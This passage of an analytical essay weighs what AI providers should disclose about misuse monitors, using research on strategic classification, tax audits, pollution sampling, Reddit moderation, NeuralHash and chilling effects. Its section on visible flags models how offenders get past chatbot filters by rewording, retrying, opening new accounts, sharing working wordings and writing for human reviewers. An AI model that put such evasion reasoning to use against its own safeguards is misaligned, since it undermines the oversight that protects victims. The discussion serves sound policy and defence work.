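The researchers also ran simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender. Each simulated applicant learned about a secret classifier from a sample of other people's results, then adjusted features such as card use and the number of credit inquiries. With small samples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. With samples as large as 4,096, it still lowered accuracy by about four points, because many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped just short of the threshold for approval. When applicants had little information, secrecy led the lender to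 reject about half of the creditworthy people it would otherwise have approved. Applicants with few connections on the site had the least to learn from, so secrecy hurt them most.

These results depend on the lender being what the researchers call "optimistic", meaning that it designs its classifier for applicants who know the rule, then hides the rule without allowing for their wrong guesses. Ghalme and colleagues also showed that a lender that could predict those guesses could design for them. They acknowledged that the price of opacity can be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes correct the classifier's errors.

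Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, had measured the harm from publishing an algorithm rather than from keeping it secret. They divided the designer's losses under a published algorithm by its losses under a secret one. They assumed that people report truthfully when the algorithm is secret, so secrecy stops all gaming and only transparency can add to the designer's losses. The two papers differ mainly over what people do when they don't know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people guess, which is more realistic for anyone with a strong reason to get past the monitor.

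The effect of keeping a misuse monitor's details secret depends on which users need to adapt to it. Most honest users never change a prompt to satisfy a classifier, so hiding its details doesn't confuse them. But a penetration tester may have to show that her work is authorized. If the provider would accept her contract with the server's owner as evidence but doesn't tell her so, she may guess wrongly about what to submit and be refused. An extortionist who guesses wrongly is also refused, which is what the provider wants. The provider can help the tester without helping the extortionist much by publishing what evidence it accepts and keeping the classifier's features secret.

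### Faking a feature or really improving

In the school example, buying books doesn't make a child any better at school, but other changes do improve what the decision-maker cares about. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, built a model of hiring that includes both kinds. Education is a causal feature because it makes a worker more productive, and talented people can acquire it more easily. Wearing glasses is a correlational feature. It is more common among talented people, but it takes almost no effort to copy and has no effect on their work.

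This example uses invented numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions. A firm has 100 applicants, half of them talented, and pays a wage of 100. A talented worker produces 150 and an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds 40 to either worker's output. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the others wear glasses. Education costs a talented applicant 60 and an untalented one 120.

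If the algorithm is secret, nobody gets an education. The firm hires the 50 people with glasses, gains 50 on each of the 40 talented ones and loses 100 on each of the other 10, for a profit of 1,000. If the firm publishes the algorithm, everyone buys glasses, so glasses no longer signal talent. The talented applicants then have to distinguish themselves through education, which the others cannot afford. The firm hires 50 educated, talented people and gains 90 on each, for a profit of 4,500.

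Education's effect on productivity accounts for 2,000 of the extra 3,500. The other 1,500 comes from better sorting, because talented people could afford education that the others could not. A firm can therefore gain from transparency both because people really improve and because talented people face lower costs than the others.

Secrecy is better for the firm if education is too expensive for everyone. The firm still makes 1,000 with a secret algorithm, but if it publishes the algorithm, everyone wears glasses, nobody is educated, and it does best to hire no one. Wang and colleagues found other conditions in which secrecy is better for the firm, and some in which it makes no difference. They also found that applicants usually lose when the firm gains. In the example, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of earning 100 under secrecy without spending anything. Under transparency, she is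 certain to get the job but pays 60 for her education, so her expected gain falls from 80 to 40.

The wording of a prompt is like the glasses. An extortionist doesn't become a student by adding "for a university course", so a provider that publishes such signals loses information and gains nothing. Permission to test a server is closer to education, because obtaining it makes a tester's work lawful, and an extortionist can't get it from his victim. A user who reads the rules and tries an exploit on her own machine instead of somebody else's has also made her work lawful. The model therefore supports disclosing rules and ways to get verified much more strongly than disclosing a classifier's signals.

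### Visible flags and limits on retries

Anthropic argued that visible safeguards have to be broader because people can probe them. The example below, again with invented numbers, shows how large that effect could be and how much of it a provider could avoid by limiting retries.

A provider can choose between two filters. The narrow one lets through 10% of an offender's reworded attempts and wrongly flags 0.02% of permitted requests. The broad one lets through only 2% of attempts but wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests. Each attempt is independent of the others, and because flags are visible, the offender knows when he has failed and tries again. If p is the chance that one attempt gets through, his chance of at least one success in n attempts is

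1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Filter | False flags per million permitted requests | One try | Ten tries | Ban after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 200 | 10% | 65% | 27% |
| Broad | 10,000 | 2% | 18% | 6% |

With ten tries, an offender has a 65% chance of getting past the narrow filter. The provider can reduce that to 18% by switching to the broad filter, but it will then wrongly flag 50 times as many permitted requests. Anthropic described this trade-off.

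Hiding the flags is another option. Suppose the offender cannot tell a weakened answer from a good one, so he gets only one useful try. His chance of getting past the narrow filter then falls to 10%, compared with 27% under visible flags and a ban after three tries. The ban thus achieves about 70% of the reduction that perfect secrecy would, and honest users still get their notices.

Banning users for repeated flags will also catch some honest users, and how many depends heavily on the filter. Suppose the provider bans anyone with three flags. An honest user who sends 100 permitted requests has about an 8% chance of being banned under the broad filter and roughly a one-in-a-million chance under the narrow one. Limits on retries therefore work best with a narrow filter. These figures assume that false flags fall evenly on all users, but some users are falsely flagged more often than others.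 If the narrow filter flags 2% of a penetration tester's requests, she has about a one-in-three chance of being banned after 100 of them. A person should review her account before the provider closes it.

Assuming that attempts are independent can understate or overstate an offender's chance of success. An offender who learns from each refusal might raise his chance from 10% on the first try to 20% on the second and 30% on the third. His chance of getting past the narrow filter before the ban would then be about 50%, instead of 27%. But if the filter detects the underlying request whatever the wording, ten tries may give him little more chance than one.

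New accounts weaken the limit much more. With four accounts, the offender gets 12 tries and a 72% chance of getting past the narrow filter, which is higher than his chance with ten tries and no ban. His chance against the broad filter is 22%. The ban then works mainly by making him pay for new accounts. If each account costs $20, a success costs him about $74 on average with the narrow filter and $340 with the broad one. Neither amount would discourage someone who expects a large ransom. If an identity check raised the cost of a usable account to $500, a success against the narrow filter would cost about $1,800, and the provider would not have to flag any more honest requests.

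Evasion becomes even easier if offenders share what they learn, which was Swire's third condition. Once one offender posts a wording that works, others need only one try and one account each. A limit on retries won't stop them until the provider finds the wording and retrains the filter to catch it.

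## Experiments and episodes in which people learned how they were monitored

The numbers in these models are mostly invented, but several researchers have measured how people respond to learning something about a monitor. None of the people they studied were using an AI service, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. The results still suggest which kinds of disclosure people exploit and which make them comply.

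### Kenyan phone users who saw the scoring rule

Some lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend a customer based on how she uses her phone. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test what happens when the scoring rule is public. Financial regulations stopped the researchers from making loans, so the app paid rewards instead. In one weekly challenge, it offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

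Each week, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the goal, or also the formula and sliders for calculating what they would earn. In one example from the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the app would pay 200 shillings, minus one for every ten texts sent, minus one for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus five for every ten calls made. The researchers knew each person's real income from a survey, so they could measure how far each payment was from what it should have been.

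The 2025 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports that revealing an ordinary scoring rule raised the typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The true increase could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

The researchers also designed a second rule that allowed for gaming. They first paid people to change one habit at a time, to learn how hard each habit was to change. In their model, someone who earns b for each extra call or text, and for whom changing a habit by x costs ½cx², does best to change it by

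x = b / c

Sending fewer texts is easy, so c is only 0.035. The ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, so a typical person would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The second rule deducted 0.107 cents, so the expected drop was about three texts. The second rule put more of its weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

When the researchers published this second rule, the typical error was $4.13, only 9.3% higher than under the ordinary rule when it was secret. Planning for disclosure removed more than half of the damage that disclosure caused. This supports Hardt and colleagues' argument that a published classifier can work well if its designer expects gaming.

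Participants who knew only the goal often guessed wrong. When asked to look like high earners, they tended to send more texts, although the rule rewarded sending fewer. Across all the challenges, about 61% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule penalised when the rule was secret, compared with about 26% when people could see it. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence that errors rose is stronger than the evidence about which habits people changed.

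The result for the income challenge alone is fragile. Revealing the ordinary rule raised the error by 19% in the 2020 version of the paper but by less than 4% in the 2025 version. The average across all challenges was 23% in both versions, and the later figure is more reliable because it is based on about five times as much data.

The experiment may understate how much chatbot users would evade monitoring, because ten extra calls earned only about five cents and an extortionist has far more to gain. It may also overstate evasion, because the rules used at most three habits and fitted on a phone screen. Few people could do much with the weights of a large classifier unless they had software to search for a wording that passed.

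The researchers mention two cases with higher stakes. After Colombia told local officials how it decided who was eligible for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. In the other case, a phone lender kept its rule secret, but a con man probed its decisions for months with 30 SIM cards and worked out what the rule rewarded. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

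### American cities and a published pollution schedule

A provider might publish when it monitors and keep the rest of its method secret. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this for decades. Counties must keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit, but many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, because daily sampling costs roughly twice as much. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before each year begins.

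Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that sampled the air once every six days. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the gap. The gap was also absent around sites that sampled every day, and it disappeared where the EPA had retired the monitor.

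The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. If pollution at ground level changed by the same proportions, the official samples would understate a county's average by about 1.3% in ordinary times and by more than 5% when the county was in danger of breaking the limit.

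Local governments seem to have helped. They sometimes issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on days when they expect bad air. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined.

The gap came from cleaner air on monitored days. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have sampled and changed little on the others. Publishing the schedule therefore seems to have produced slightly cleaner air one day in six without making the other days worse. In Lazear's comparison, drivers slowed down on the patrolled road and drove as before everywhere else. The main harm was that regulators used measurements from the cleaner days to decide whether the whole year was acceptable.

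Around sites that took samples every three days, the gap was under 0.3%, which Zou could not distinguish from zero. That schedule was just as public, but it gave polluters less opportunity to adjust. Likewise, a provider worried about disclosing its method may do better by monitoring more of the dangerous conversations than by hiding which ones it monitors.

Zou did not compare the public schedule with a secret one. He suggested that random dates could reduce gaming, but thought they would be hard to arrange because staff have to collect the samples by hand and local officials might find out the dates anyway. In this system, the organisations that run the monitors can also have something to hide. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

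### Audit letters in Minnesota and Denmark

Taxpayers in Minnesota learned only that someone would check their returns, whereas the Kenyan participants and the American cities learned how or when someone would measure them. In January 1995 the state's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen people, before they filed their tax returns, to say that it would closely examine those returns and might also look at earlier years if it found irregularities.

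NBER Reporter (2002) points out that a region may have more audits because the authorities already suspect its taxpayers, so it is hard to learn what audits do by comparing regions. The Minnesota experiment avoided this problem by choosing at random who got the letter.

In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001) found that low- and middle-income people who got the letter increased their tax payments compared with people who did not. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to cheat, such as the self-employed and farmers, and was not statistically significant among people without self-employment or farm income. This looks like deterrence, because the extra payments came mostly from people who could have hidden income.

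The results for high earners are harder to explain. Blumenthal and colleagues found that the tax reported by high earners who got a letter fell sharply compared with similar people who got none. According to Tax Notes, the fall was among those with self-employment or farm income. But the state's analysis, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), described a mixed response from high earners, with only a slight net effect on taxes. Both analyses used the same letters, so the disagreement must come from how they handled the data. The department had divided its sample into six groups by income and risk, which left few high earners. A few people with an unusual year could therefore have moved the average.

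If the fall was real, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) offers a possible reason. A wealthy taxpayer may treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose she owes $50,000 and expects the auditor to settle for half of whatever is missing. If she reports $45,000, she ends up paying $47,500. If she reports $40,000, she pays $45,000. If she didn't know an audit was coming, she might report $45,000 to avoid attracting attention. Once she knows the audit is certain, she no longer has that reason to report more, and she expects to pay less by starting low.

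Something similar could happen with human review of chatbot conversations. An extortionist who knows a person will read his flagged chat can write for that reader as well as for the model, for example by claiming that a client asked him to test the server.

The department also sent two other letters, each to about 20,000 people, that did not threaten an audit. One described what taxes pay for. The other reported that federal audits showed people voluntarily pay 93% of the income tax they owe, and that a small number of deliberate cheats owe most of the rest. The second letter is a form of results disclosure. Coleman credited it with a modest increase in reported income and taxes, but economists who later analysed the same letters found no effect, so this is weak evidence for or against disclosing results.

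A larger experiment in Denmark separated the effect of being audited from the effect of being warned. The economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority to randomly split more than 40,000 people into a group that was audited without warning for 2007 and a group that was not audited, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. The next year, they randomly gave people from both groups a zero, 50% or 100% chance of an audit and told them about it in advance.

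The warnings increased the income that people reported themselves, and a warning of a certain audit increased it more than a warning of a 50% chance. People whom the authority had audited the year before also reported more. Neither the warnings nor the earlier audits had an effect on income that employers and banks had already reported, because people could hardly hide it. Self-reported income was about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected. Detected evasion per krone was therefore more than 100 times as high for self-reported income as for income that others had reported.

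Danish officials could explain exactly how they checked wages without helping anyone evade, because other people hold the evidence, as they do with credit records. A chatbot provider has the full conversation, but the user wrote half of it and chose what to leave out.

The letters also promised far more scrutiny than a provider usually can. A user who reads that staff "may" review flagged conversations has no reason to expect a 50% chance of review, let alone a certainty. The Danish result suggests that a vaguer warning would have a smaller effect. Warnings can also upset honest people. A St. Paul newspaper reported in February 1995 that many recipients of the Minnesota letter were upset, and most had presumably done nothing wrong.

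### Reddit users who learned why a post was removed

Volunteer moderators run each discussion forum on Reddit and remove posts that break its rules. Sometimes they or their automated tools explain why, and sometimes the post just disappears. In Europe, the law now often requires an explanation, but explanations were largely optional when Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied them in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019).

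"Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?" (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study how users behaved after being told why their posts were removed. It also sorted the explanations by topic. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that would have to send millions of them.

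The study was observational. Moderators chose who got an explanation, and they may have chosen people who looked likely to improve. This could make explanations look effective even if they did nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderators remove posts by 500 newcomers who misunderstood a rule and 500 trolls. Without any explanation, 20% of the newcomers and 60% of the trolls would have their next post removed. The moderators explain the removal to 400 of the newcomers and 100 of the trolls, and the explanations change nobody's behaviour. The next post would still be removed for only 28% of the people who got an explanation, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

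| Group | Newcomers | Trolls | Next post removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 400 | 100 | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Received none | 100 | 400 | 260 of 500 (52%) |

The explanations would appear to cut removals almost in half even though they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as how often someone has posted before, but not for a moderator's hunch that someone means well.

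Even a real fall in removals would be as hard to interpret as a fall in flags, because some users may have learned only to reword forbidden posts to get past the filter.

Later Reddit studies have the same difficulty to varying degrees. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, found that users who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. But people who read guidelines may already be more cooperative. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used statistical methods designed to estimate cause and effect, and found that seeing an explanation given to someone else also changed observers' behavior. If so, a public explanation can teach many people at once, including anyone looking for the filter's limits.

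*Who, Why, and How* examined nearly 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 and found that users' later behavior varied with who moderated them, what they had done and how the message was worded. The sample is large enough to almost rule out chance, but the differences could also reflect how moderators chose to handle each case. Reddit's moderators could settle whether explaining a removal changes users' behavior in a few weeks by having a computer randomly choose which removals to explain.

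Most people whose posts moderators remove want to take part in the forum, and can do so if they follow its rules. This makes them a good comparison for a user whose harmless request triggered a classifier, but a poor one for an extortionist, because no version of his request is acceptable.

### Apple's photo matching and Microsoft's PhotoDNA

Apple disclosed far more about a monitor than companies usually do, before switching it on. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and compare it with codes from child-safety organisations. Apple would be able to examine a user's matching photos only once there were about 30. If a reviewer then confirmed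 that they showed child sexual abuse, Apple would report the user. Apple published the threshold and a technical description of the design.

The matching function, called NeuralHash, had to run on customers' phones, so Apple could not have kept it secret for long. Within two weeks a developer had found a version of it in already released iPhone software and rebuilt it on an ordinary computer. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Researchers also showed that small edits to a photo could change its code, which would let an offender avoid a match.

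The false matches might have been used to frame someone. An attacker who knew the code of a listed image could make harmless-looking pictures with the same code and send 30 of them to a victim. Apple answered that the version people had found was not the final one, and that a second, secret matching function on its own servers would check every match before a reviewer saw it. So Apple had planned for outsiders to learn the first method and relied on secrecy only for the second. Nobody outside Apple could test whether the second check would have worked.

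The most damaging objection was that Apple's system could be made to search for other pictures, even if its code had no flaws. Critics feared that governments would order Apple to add political images. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only codes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied, but dozens of civil liberties groups still asked it to drop the plan. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the system in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. This explanation did not depend on the risk that offenders would evade the system.

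Disclosure let the public reject a monitor that many people did not want on their phones. The episode is not evidence that disclosure made the monitor useless. A company that fears public rejection has a motive for secrecy that has nothing to do with evaders.

Microsoft took the opposite approach with PhotoDNA, an older tool for the same task, developed in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. Microsoft provides it to companies and child-protection organisations under confidentiality terms, and the matching usually runs on a company's servers, where offenders cannot examine the software. Outsiders still figured out much of how it works, and researchers have since altered images so that PhotoDNA fails to match them. But this took more than a decade, compared with two weeks for NeuralHash.

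Part of that difference comes from where the software runs, not from confidentiality. Confidentiality also made it hard to check independently how often PhotoDNA is wrong. Many offenders do not seem to try to evade it. Companies that have said publicly for years that they scan for known abuse images still find very large numbers of them.

### Measured effects by kind of disclosure

| Kind of disclosure | Case | Effect | Main limit |
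|---|---|---|---|
| Existence disclosure | Audit letters in Minnesota and Denmark | More income reported by people who could have hidden it; disputed for high earners in Minnesota | Promised a far higher chance of a check than a chatbot user faces |
| Rule disclosure | Guidelines on Reddit | Readers more likely to see a removal as fair | Readers chose themselves |
| Method disclosure: formula | Phone users in Kenya | Errors up 23%, or 9% with a rule that allowed for gaming | Tiny rewards and simple rules |
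| Method disclosure: timing | Air monitoring in the US | 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days, over 7% near the limit | No secret schedule for comparison |
| Method disclosure: software | Apple's NeuralHash | Outsiders found ways to fool it within weeks | Apple never used it on real photos |
| Event notice | Explanations on Reddit | Lower odds of a later removal | Moderators chose who got one |
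| Results disclosure | Minnesota letter on how few people cheat | Modest increase in one analysis, none in another | The two analyses disagree |

The best experiment on each side, one in Denmark and one in Kenya, assigned people at random. Danish taxpayers who learned that a check was likely behaved more honestly, while Kenyan participants who learned how an app's score worked made it less accurate. These results fit the distinction between disclosing that monitoring exists and disclosing how it works, but the Danish taxpayers also risked a penalty and the Kenyan participants had permission to game the app. A cleaner test would disclose different things to people in the same situation.

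An AI provider could run an experiment by showing a short notice about human review to a random half of its new users. If one user in 1,000 normally breaks a serious rule in a given month, and the notice reduces that rate by a tenth, the provider would need about 1.5 million users in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest companies could do this easily, but an academic would need their help.

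The provider would also need a second way to measure misuse, because flags from the monitor it had just described could not show whether users had been deterred or were evading it. Zou used satellite measurements, which the cities were not trying to influence. A provider could keep the conversations from both halves and score them later with a new classifier that nobody had been able to probe.

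## Chilling effects on legitimate users

A provider can show a notice about human review to half of its new users and measure whether the notice reduces permitted questions as well as misuse. Such a chilling effect gives providers another reason to say little about their monitors, since people can't be afraid of a monitor they don't know about. The strength of that reason depends on how many people the notices deter and whether silence would prevent this.

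### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

The law professor Frederick Schauer set out a classic version of chilling effects theory in 1978. According to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), Schauer thought that people avoid lawful speech mainly because laws are vague and they fear prosecution. Courts can also make mistakes, so a cautious person stays well away from anything that might look illegal.

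The same reasoning applies to a nurse who wants to ask a chatbot which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Let b be the value of the answer to her, q the chance that the provider wrongly closes her account over it, and L what she would then lose. If she cares only about the average outcome, she asks when

b > q × L

Suppose an answer is worth $2 to a legitimate user and her account is worth $500. She will ask her question if she thinks the chance of losing the account is below 0.4%, or one in 250. If the true chance is one in 100,000 but a vague notice leads her to guess one in 100, she won't ask because of a mistake the provider could correct.

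In his later book *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) proposes a "new conformity theory", in which people who feel watched move towards what they think others expect of them, even if punishment is unlikely. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) quotes him as saying that this behaviour is "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes". Under this theory, the nurse might not want a stranger to read her question about overdoses even if she knows that her account is safe.

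If Schauer is right, a provider can reduce the chilling effect by making fewer mistakes and stating its rules clearly. Penney's account implies that some of the effect would remain even then, and that letting fewer people read the chats would help more.

### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

Schauer conceded that his assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Researchers got a chance to test them in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies.

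For his 2016 study, Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, and fitted one straight line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after:

views = a + b × t + c × A + d × m

Here t counts the months from the start, A is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and m counts the months since. So c is the immediate change in views, and d is the change in the monthly trend. When Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza, c was −693,617, a drop equal to just under 25% of the views in May 2013. The trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

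| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| The same without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 that raise most privacy concerns | About 26% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% or 7%, depending on the method; not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure | 2%; not statistically significant |

Compared with all of Wikipedia, there is an extra fall of about ten percentage points that the revelations could have caused. The security articles are a less steady benchmark than Penney suggests, because a 19% fall in them would account for most of the 26% fall.

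The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015. In December 2018 it submitted a declaration by Penney as evidence, and the US government hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to review it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, so the revelations could not have started their decline. Total views without the Hamas article peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Penney's model assumes a break in June, but when Salzberg moved the assumed break to May, he found one there too. He also objected that the comparison articles had followed different trends from the start.

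Penney (2019) replied in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that Salzberg had illustrated his case with the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which few people would worry about reading. Views of the four articles that people rated most sensitive, including "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", fell abruptly in June. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the headline figure, because the harmless articles were among the most popular and counted heavily towards the total. The court's December 2019 ruling against Wikimedia did not depend on page views. Wikimedia lost because it had not shown that the NSA was monitoring its communications, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*.

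How long the effect lasted is even less certain. Salzberg found that from 2015 to 2018 average views were often back at the level of the earlier peak months. But his later figures include people reading on phones, whereas Penney counted only desktop views, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes. Readers were moving to phones throughout this period, which would exaggerate both the decline Penney found after June 2013 and the recovery Salzberg found later. The shift to phones is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month. A seasonal dip is a better one, because views also fell in the summer of 2012 and the model doesn't adjust for the time of year.

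Some readers probably did avoid the most alarming topics for a while. The data don't support a precise percentage or a permanent effect.

### Google searches and reminders of surveillance

The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews studied the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They collected Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Almost 6,000 people each rated one term on several measures, including how likely searching for it was to get them into trouble with the US government. Searches for terms that rated high on this measure fell by roughly 10% after the revelations. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms.

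The size of the effect varies between versions of the paper. VICE covered a 2014 version that reported a fall of about 2.2 percentage points, while Penney cites a fall of 5%. The figures may cover different sets of terms, but either one alone makes the result look firmer than it is. Marthews and Tucker did not choose their terms at random, and the government list they used contains innocent words such as "agriculture". Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody can say how many fewer searches people made. The main data stop at the end of 2013, too early to show whether people soon went back to their old habits.

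The study does have advantages over Penney's, because it covers more topics and countries and checks the result against other periods and the amount of news coverage. Few people could have moved their searches elsewhere, because DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google by the end of the year.

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor, ran an experiment, so she did not have to separate the effect of surveillance from that of other events in June 2013. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes the study. In January 2015 she showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group and asked how willing they were to comment on, like or share it. Beforehand, 121 of them, chosen at random, had read three times that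 the NSA monitors what citizens do online.

The reminder did not make people less willing to speak overall, and it mattered only in combination with their other views. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who accepted surveillance spoke up more when they thought most Americans agreed with them and less when they thought they were in the minority. This fits Penney's theory of conformity better than Schauer's theory of punishment, since the people who changed their behaviour were the ones who approved of being watched.

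A sample of 255 people is small for such a complicated pattern. Sorting them by reminder, by majority or minority opinion, and by three levels of support for surveillance would leave about 21 people in each group. Stoycheff also measured what people said they would do on Facebook, where friends can see a post. A chatbot user's only audience is the provider, so the user faces less pressure to agree with a majority.

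### What people tell chatbots

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of their emails' contents. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 26% mental health and 13% legal matters. Respondents almost certainly answered before OpenAI's August 2025 statement on police referrals, because the study came out that same month. This makes the survey a useful baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated its questions since.

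In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women feared that the government could see chats about reproductive health, including abortion. They thought a user's location or certain words might get a conversation flagged as criminal. Other participants expected a chatbot to treat abortion like any other subject, or with extra care. One woman saw little risk because she was "just a normal human being" asking about her health.

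*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Several liked chatbots because they felt more private than talking to a person, especially if they had not come out. One man who was otherwise positive about chatbots would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with one. People who have not come out benefit most from a confidential listener, but a leak would also harm them most. If a monitoring notice deterred them from using chatbots, some would have nobody else to ask.

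These studies measure concern much better than they measure avoidance. None of them shows whether a notice about human review or police reports changes what people type, and neither do the angry reactions to OpenAI's August 2025 post. There is even less evidence on crime and politics, and Stoycheff's Facebook experiment remains the closest test for politics.

### People in crisis

A chilling effect could be fatal if it keeps someone with suicidal thoughts from talking about them. OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police should reassure some adults, but a teenager who knows that the company may alert her parents has a reason to keep quiet.

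Whether the alerts do more good than harm depends on how many teenagers they silence. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, and that its advice helps 10% of them. Suppose that alerts to parents would help another 5%, but that a share s of the teenagers stop confiding once they know about the alerts. The announced alerts then help more teenagers overall if

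(1 − s) × 15% > 10%

This holds as long as s is below one third. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out teenagers whose parents react with violence or throw them out. A provider that announces alerts should find out what s is, and OpenAI has not published an estimate.

On these assumptions, secret alerts would help 150 of the 1,000, but only at first. A teenager whose parents suddenly know what she told a chatbot will work out how they learned it and probably tell her friends. A notice that says who gets an alert, when, and how much they see would at least let her judge the risk. Without one, she may think her parents can read the conversation itself, which they can't.

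### Researchers in biology and security

Schauer's theory fits professional researchers better than Penney's. A penetration tester has good reason to fear being wrongly flagged, but she isn't embarrassed about exploit code. The AI safety researchers who avoided Claude Fable 5 while its limits were hidden feared getting a degraded answer more than being watched by a reviewer. These people need a lower error rate or a way to prove who they are, and anonymity or reassurance would help them little.

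A notice addressed to one user may also have a stronger effect than a general one. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a chapter by Marthews and Tucker, compares a driver's panic at the sight of a police car with the same driver's indifference to mass surveillance. The police car suggests that somebody is interested in this driver in particular. A tester may give little thought to a general statement that Anthropic monitors everyone, but a notice that her own request triggered a cybersecurity check could make her drop a legitimate project. The notice should therefore tell her whether the flag counts against her account.

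If honest researchers leave, the monitor will appear to improve. Suppose a provider receives 950 exploit requests from testers and 50 from criminals, and its classifier flags 20% of the testers' requests and 90% of the criminals'. It flags 190 requests from testers and 45 from criminals, so 19% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the flags drive away 40% of the testers' requests, while the criminals stay because they have more to gain. The classifier then flags 114 requests from testers and still flags 45 from criminals, so 28% of its flags are correct. The provider could report this as a gain in accuracy, although it came entirely from deterring lawful work.

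### Growth in ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT's popularity is the obvious argument that monitoring doesn't put people off. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that Sam Altman reported 800 million weekly users in early October 2025. In late September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, though that total may include people who use its other products. This growth of up to 50% followed wide coverage of the scanning and, from February 2026, of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Users did not leave in large numbers, whatever they thought of the monitoring.

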